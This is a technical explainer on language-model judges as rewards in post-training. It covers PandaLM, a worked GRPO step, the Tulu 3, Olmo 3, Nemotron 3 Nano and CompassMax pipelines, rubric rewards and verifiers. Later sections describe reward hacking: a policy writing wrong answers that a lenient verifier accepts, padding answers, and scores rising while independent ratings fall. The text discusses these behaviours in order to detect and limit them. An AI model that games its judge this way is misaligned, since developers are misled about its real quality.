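Post-training turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Developers can use a judge here to choose between trained models, to label pairs of answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), or to score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning depends most heavily on the judge, because every update pushes the model toward whatever the judge scores highly.

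### PandaLM's choice of training settings

The earliest example is PandaLM, which Wang and colleagues used to choose training settings for five small models. For each model they tried four learning rates, two optimizers and two schedules for lowering the learning rate, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, giving 80 versions per model. Comparing every pair would take 3,160 comparisons, so they split the versions into four blocks of 20, found the best in each block by comparing one version after another, and then compared the four winners. That takes 79 comparisons per model. Running each comparison twice for all five models gives 790, close to the paper's total of 800.

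On 170 requests, human graders preferred the chosen versions' answers an average of 79.8 times and those of models trained with Alpaca's default settings 25.2 times. The chosen version won for all five models, with scores from 68–26 (OPT-7B) to 88–25 (Cerebras-GPT-6.7B). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also favored the chosen version of all five models.

The gain may be somewhat overstated. The paper calls the 170 requests a validation set in one place and a test set in another, so PandaLM may have chosen the settings on the same requests that the human graders later saw. Longer training may also explain part of the improvement. The default was three passes through the data, while the four chosen settings for which the paper reports the number of passes all use four or five. Training longer with the default settings would have been an easy alternative to test. Cerebras-GPT also did worse on standard benchmarks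 with its new settings, even though it had the most human wins, so a model can do better with a judge but lose accuracy on other tests.

Choosing among 80 versions gives a model little chance to adapt to the judge's mistakes, but in reinforcement learning the policy gets feedback from the judge at every step.

### One reinforcement learning step with a judge

Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late, and the judge grades replies from 1 to 5. One step of GRPO, which J1's developers used to train their judge, works as follows when it trains the policy instead:

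1. The policy writes a group of replies, here four.
2. The judge grades them 4, 4, 5 and 3.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean grade (4) from each grade and divides by the standard deviation (0.71). The results, called advantages, are 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41.
4. The update makes the third reply more likely and the fourth less likely.

Suppose the policy can write only these four replies, each with a probability of 25%. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.35 to the third reply's logit (the score used to compute its probability) and subtracts 0.35 from the fourth's. The third reply's probability rises to 34.5%, and the fourth's falls to 17.0%. The other two end at 24.2% each, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that affect all of the policy's answers.

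If all four grades were equal, the advantages would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from them. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the developers avoid this by dropping every group with identical rewards and sampling new requests until the batch is full.

GRPO can cancel a change to the rewards without anyone noticing, as with J1's negative reward for wrong verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave judges a bonus during training for judging a pair correctly in both orders. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct judgment within a group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation removed almost all of its effect.

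Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences that may be only noise. The Olmo 3 developers subtract the mean but don't divide, so scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68 give advantages of 0, 0, 0.02 and −0.02 instead of 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41.

The grading format determines how many judge calls are needed. For a group of eight answers, pointwise grading takes 8 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 8 × 7, or 56. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes a way to use a pairwise judge with fewer calls. The developers arrange the answers in a circle and compare each one only with the next. Eight answers then take 8 calls, and each answer appears once in first place and once in second, which helps balance out position bias. NVIDIA used 128 requests per step with 16 answers each, so the circle took 2,048 calls per step, while comparing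 every pair once would have taken 15,360. The drawback is that each answer's reward depends on only two comparisons.

### What published pipelines used

Developers have used both prompted and fine-tuned judges in post-training. The Allen Institute for AI prompted general models to act as judges in the pipelines described in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3*. NVIDIA fine-tuned a judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, and the online shopping company Shopee fine-tuned one for CompassMax-V3-Thinking, the model described in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025).

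| Pipeline | What the judge graded | Judge | Fine-tuned to grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | Answers, to form pairs for DPO | GPT-4o | No |
| *Olmo 3* | Answers, to form pairs for DPO | GPT-4.1 | No |
| *Olmo 3* | Chat answers in reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B | No |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Chat answers in reinforcement learning | Qwen3 235B, trained with GRPO | Yes |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Answers about long documents | Qwen3 235B | No |
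| *Each Prompt Matters* | Answers to requests with a reference answer | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B, trained with GRPO | Yes |

Step 3.5 Flash (2026) also describes a purpose-trained judge, so three of these five pipelines used one for part of the reward. Five reports are too few to show how common the practice is, but all three teams trained a new judge instead of using a published one such as Prometheus 2 or Skywork-Critic. A judge released today will probably be more useful for evaluation, or as a recipe to copy, than as a ready-made reward.

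Judges also grade a small part of the training data in some of these pipelines. In the Nemotron 3 Nano stage that relies mainly on automatic checks, language models grade about 15,000 of roughly 350,000 tasks. Programs check nearly all the others by comparing answers, running unit tests or inspecting a database after the model uses its tools.

#### Tulu 3: the choice of judge made little difference

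For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated four answers to each request on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, using a scale from 1 to 5. The developers averaged each answer's ratings and paired the best answer with a random lower-rated one for DPO.

They also had five prompted judges label the same 10,000 requests, then trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B reached 57.2, so an open judge did practically as well as GPT-4o. For comparison, changing only the random seed in an earlier training stage moved the 8B model's average by 0.3 points. But this test used a fixed set of answers, and the choice of judge may matter more when the policy keeps generating new ones.

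Reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The developers hadn't tuned the reward model, so these results aren't strong evidence against the method. In the final stage, they replaced the reward model with programs that check whether mathematics answers are correct and whether responses follow precise instructions.

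#### Olmo 3: prompted judges for chat

The Olmo 3 developers first tried to improve on this process by switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. The new pairs were no better, and some versions were worse. The developers suspected the answers had become too similar in quality. They then made sure each set included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. They found this critical to the quality of the pairs.

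They built some of their preference pairs without a judge, taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better. DPO on these pairs raised a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 72.9, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 64.5.

For reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scored each chat answer from 0 to 1, using a reference answer if one was available. Chat requests made up 20% of the training requests for the reasoning model and 29% for the ordinary one.

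The report credits the judge with preserving chat quality. When the developers trained a 7B model only on precise instructions, it followed them better but did worse on AlpacaEval, a chat test graded by a language model. Training on the full mixture avoided this trade-off, but the mixture also added mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

Chat quality fell during reinforcement learning, even though a prompted judge supplied rewards on 29% of the requests. The 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 69.7 to 59.8, and the 7B model's dropped from 43.3 to 40.9. The loss might have been larger without the judge's rewards. Over the same stage, the 32B model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 23.3 to 57.9.

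#### Nemotron 3 Nano: a trained judge larger than the policy

NVIDIA's judge has 235 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the policy. It reads a conversation and two answers, reasons about them, and gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The training data combined human preferences with synthetic safety examples. With $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the helpfulness scores and $q$ for the ranking, the judge's own reward during training was

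$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |h_1-h_1^*| - |h_2-h_2^*| - |q-q^*|$$

The starred values are the labels, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives 5, 2 and 1 when the labels are 4, 2 and 2 loses two points. Unlike J1's reward, NVIDIA's ties the helpfulness scores to a labeled scale, so it is more reasonable to average an answer's scores from different comparisons.

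The ranking score breaks ties. If two answers both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of three points. Answers that score 5 and 4 with the same ranking stay one point apart. A pair that the judge scores as equally helpful can therefore produce a stronger training signal than a pair it scores differently.

The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during its training. That is evidence of a better judge, but it doesn't show how much the judge improved Nemotron 3 Nano.

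#### CompassMax: a small trained judge with a fixed target

Shopee, by contrast, used an 8B judge to train a much larger model, with hundreds of billions of parameters. The developers trained the judge on preference data with three possible labels instead of two, then froze it. When a reference answer is available, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge rates its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. Shopee reports that the judge clearly beat its baseline on the company's own test set.

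A reward like this provides less training signal once the policy has caught up with the reference. If 90% of the policy's answers earn a 1, all the answers in a group of eight get the same reward 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and those groups provide none. Better reference answers or a finer scoring scale would restore the signal.

### Does training the judge improve the policy?

The pipeline reports don't answer this question because the models differ in many ways. Raychev and colleagues tested it more directly on creative writing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels, and treated this evaluator as the standard of quality. They then trained smaller judges on story pairs it had labeled, and used each judge to train a policy with online DPO. For each request, the policy wrote two new stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The software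 discarded pairs whose two verdicts canceled out.

With 4B judges that gave only a verdict, the evaluator's rating of the policy peaked at 961 Elo points when the judge was trained and 476 when it was untrained. Elo ratings convert win rates into points, as in chess. With 4B judges that reasoned first, the trained judge's policy reached 803 points but fell to 501 by step 460, when the untrained judge's policy was at 542. The trained judge was therefore the better choice only if policy training stopped early enough.

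This comparison favors the trained judges because they learned from the same evaluator that rated the policies. It shows that training a policy with a judge that imitates an evaluator raises the policy's ratings from that evaluator. It is less certain that readers would agree with those ratings, because the evaluator matched Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories.

The most accurate judges weren't the best rewards in these experiments either. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the evaluator's labels more often at every size from 0.6B to 14B, but verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The reasoning may not explain this difference, because the researchers trained the verdict-only judges with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. A limited follow-up with a different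 evaluator was inconclusive.

They also found that verdict-only judges larger than the 4B policy gave further gains, so a team shouldn't assume that a judge of the policy's size is enough. Some partly trained versions of the reasoning judge produced better policies than the final, more accurate version, so it is worth saving several versions of a judge and trying each in a short training run.

The type of judge training can also matter. In their study of human critiques, Wang and colleagues compared two 7B judges as rewards for a 7B policy. They had trained one judge to reach correct verdicts and the other to also match human reviewers' reasons. After 100 steps of GRPO, four outside judges from different companies preferred the policy trained with the second judge by an average margin of 12.92%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for length doesn't explain the result. Both judges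 had been trained for judging, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a prompted model would have done as well.

### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric-based reward, the judge grades an answer on several criteria, and the software combines the results. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge's grade on it is $s_k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For the late parcel, the criteria might be that the reply gives the new delivery date (weight 3), avoids promising a refund (weight 2) and apologizes (weight 1). A reply that gives the date and apologizes but promises a refund earns 4/6, or 0.67. Plotting each criterion separately can help developers see what the policy is learning, such as when the average reward rises only because of apologies.

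Unless the judge can grade all the criteria at once, scoring eight answers on three criteria takes 24 calls. A fine-tuned judge that reads custom rubrics, such as Prometheus 2 or Flow Judge, is an obvious candidate for this grading, but most of the evidence comes from prompted judges and the 1.7B probe described earlier.

Three equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only four different rewards, so ties become common as the policy improves. The policy also gets no reward for qualities that the rubric leaves out. A sensible precaution is to keep a few criteria out of the reward and use them only to check the policy.

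### Verifiers for free-form answers

The Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 developers used programs to compare final mathematics answers with known ones. The Olmo 3 program normalizes both answers and uses algebra software to test whether they are the same. Programs like this fail when the correct answer is a sentence, or when the policy writes a correct formula in a form that the program can't parse. In one of NVIDIA's published training environments, a language model judges whether two answers are equivalent. Trained verifiers such as xVerify and CompassVerifier also do this.

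A verifier can make two kinds of error. Let $m$ be the share of correct answers that it rejects, $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $p$ the policy's true accuracy. The average reward is

$$\bar r = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

A correct answer receives an average reward of $1-m$ and a wrong one receives $f$, so random errors shrink the difference to $1-m-f$. With $m$ at 5% and $f$ at 10%, the difference is 0.85, so the policy can still learn, but more slowly.

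Systematic errors are worse, because the policy can learn to write the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the policy's accuracy stays at 50% while $f$ grows from 10% to 40%, the average reward rises from 0.53 to 0.68. Wrongly accepted answers are therefore the ones to look for when testing a verifier for this use. Running a strict program first and sending the verifier only the answers that the program can't parse also gives the policy fewer chances to benefit from the verifier's mistakes.

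### Recognizing when the policy is exploiting the judge

The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while an independent score stays flat or falls, as in the run with RRM-32B.

In Raychev and colleagues' run with the trained reasoning judge, the policy fell from 803 to 501 points. On the usual Elo scale, the evaluator would therefore prefer the policy's best version to its last about 85% of the time. They could see the peak because they saved stories for evaluation every 10 steps. The Tulu 3 developers checked their final runs every 40 to 100 steps and kept the best version. Comparing each saved version with the starting model on 500 new requests gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the win rate, which is small enough to detect a decline of this size.

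If the independent score comes from a second judge, that judge should be unrelated to the first. Agreement between several evaluators from different companies, as in Wang and colleagues' test of the two 7B judges, is more convincing than a single score. People should still read samples. The Olmo 3 developers did this informally before choosing their final models, to catch problems their tests didn't cover.

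#### Controlling length

If answers get longer during training, that is an early sign that the policy is exploiting the judge, since many judges score longer answers higher. Hidden reasoning can also get longer, even when the judge doesn't grade it. NVIDIA's judge was given only the final answers, but the policy's hidden reasoning became much longer during training, apparently because more reasoning led to slightly better answers. NVIDIA doesn't count this as exploiting the judge, but it makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

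To address this, NVIDIA adjusted the rewards by relative length within each group. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between. The software subtracts the group's average weight from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. For reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The software adjusts for the length of the final answer in the same way. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each earn a further 0.5, but only if the judge scored that response in the top fifth of the group.

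According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. This result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show which part contributed most. One weakness is that the adjustment ignores the absolute difference in length. If the reasoning in a group runs from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the longest response still gets half a point less than the shortest, the same gap as if the longest were ten times as long.

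For DPO, developers can control length when they build the data. The Olmo 3 developers kept only chat pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens, so the policy couldn't learn simply to prefer the longer answer. They also tried different limits and chose among the resulting models by both performance and length. When two models had similar average scores, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers don't help.

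#### Limiting how far the policy moves

Many reinforcement learning setups include a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The Tulu 3 developers used one. The Olmo 3 developers removed the penalty and report that this didn't cause over-optimization, but programs checked most of Olmo 3's training answers, and a program that compares numbers is harder to exploit than a judge. A team that relies mainly on a judge should keep the penalty until its own tests show that it isn't needed.

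Mixing in tasks that programs can check may also help. When the Olmo 3 developers trained on one type of task at a time, the training rewards were higher than with the full mixture, but performance on outside tests was no better. They suggest that the mixture made the policy less likely to over-optimize.

#### Refreshing the judge

As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the judge was trained on. Refreshing the judge means labeling some of the policy's recent answers and training the judge on them. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Studies by Razin and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues found that training graders on the policy's own answers, or on newer ones, made the graders more accurate on those answers, but neither study refreshed a judge partway through a policy's training.

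The new labels need to come from people, automatic checks or an unrelated stronger judge, because labels from the old judge would contain the same mistakes. The most useful answers to label are those that the old judge scores highly but the independent evaluator doesn't. The new judge's rewards aren't comparable with the old one's, so the independent evaluator and its test requests should stay the same throughout the run.
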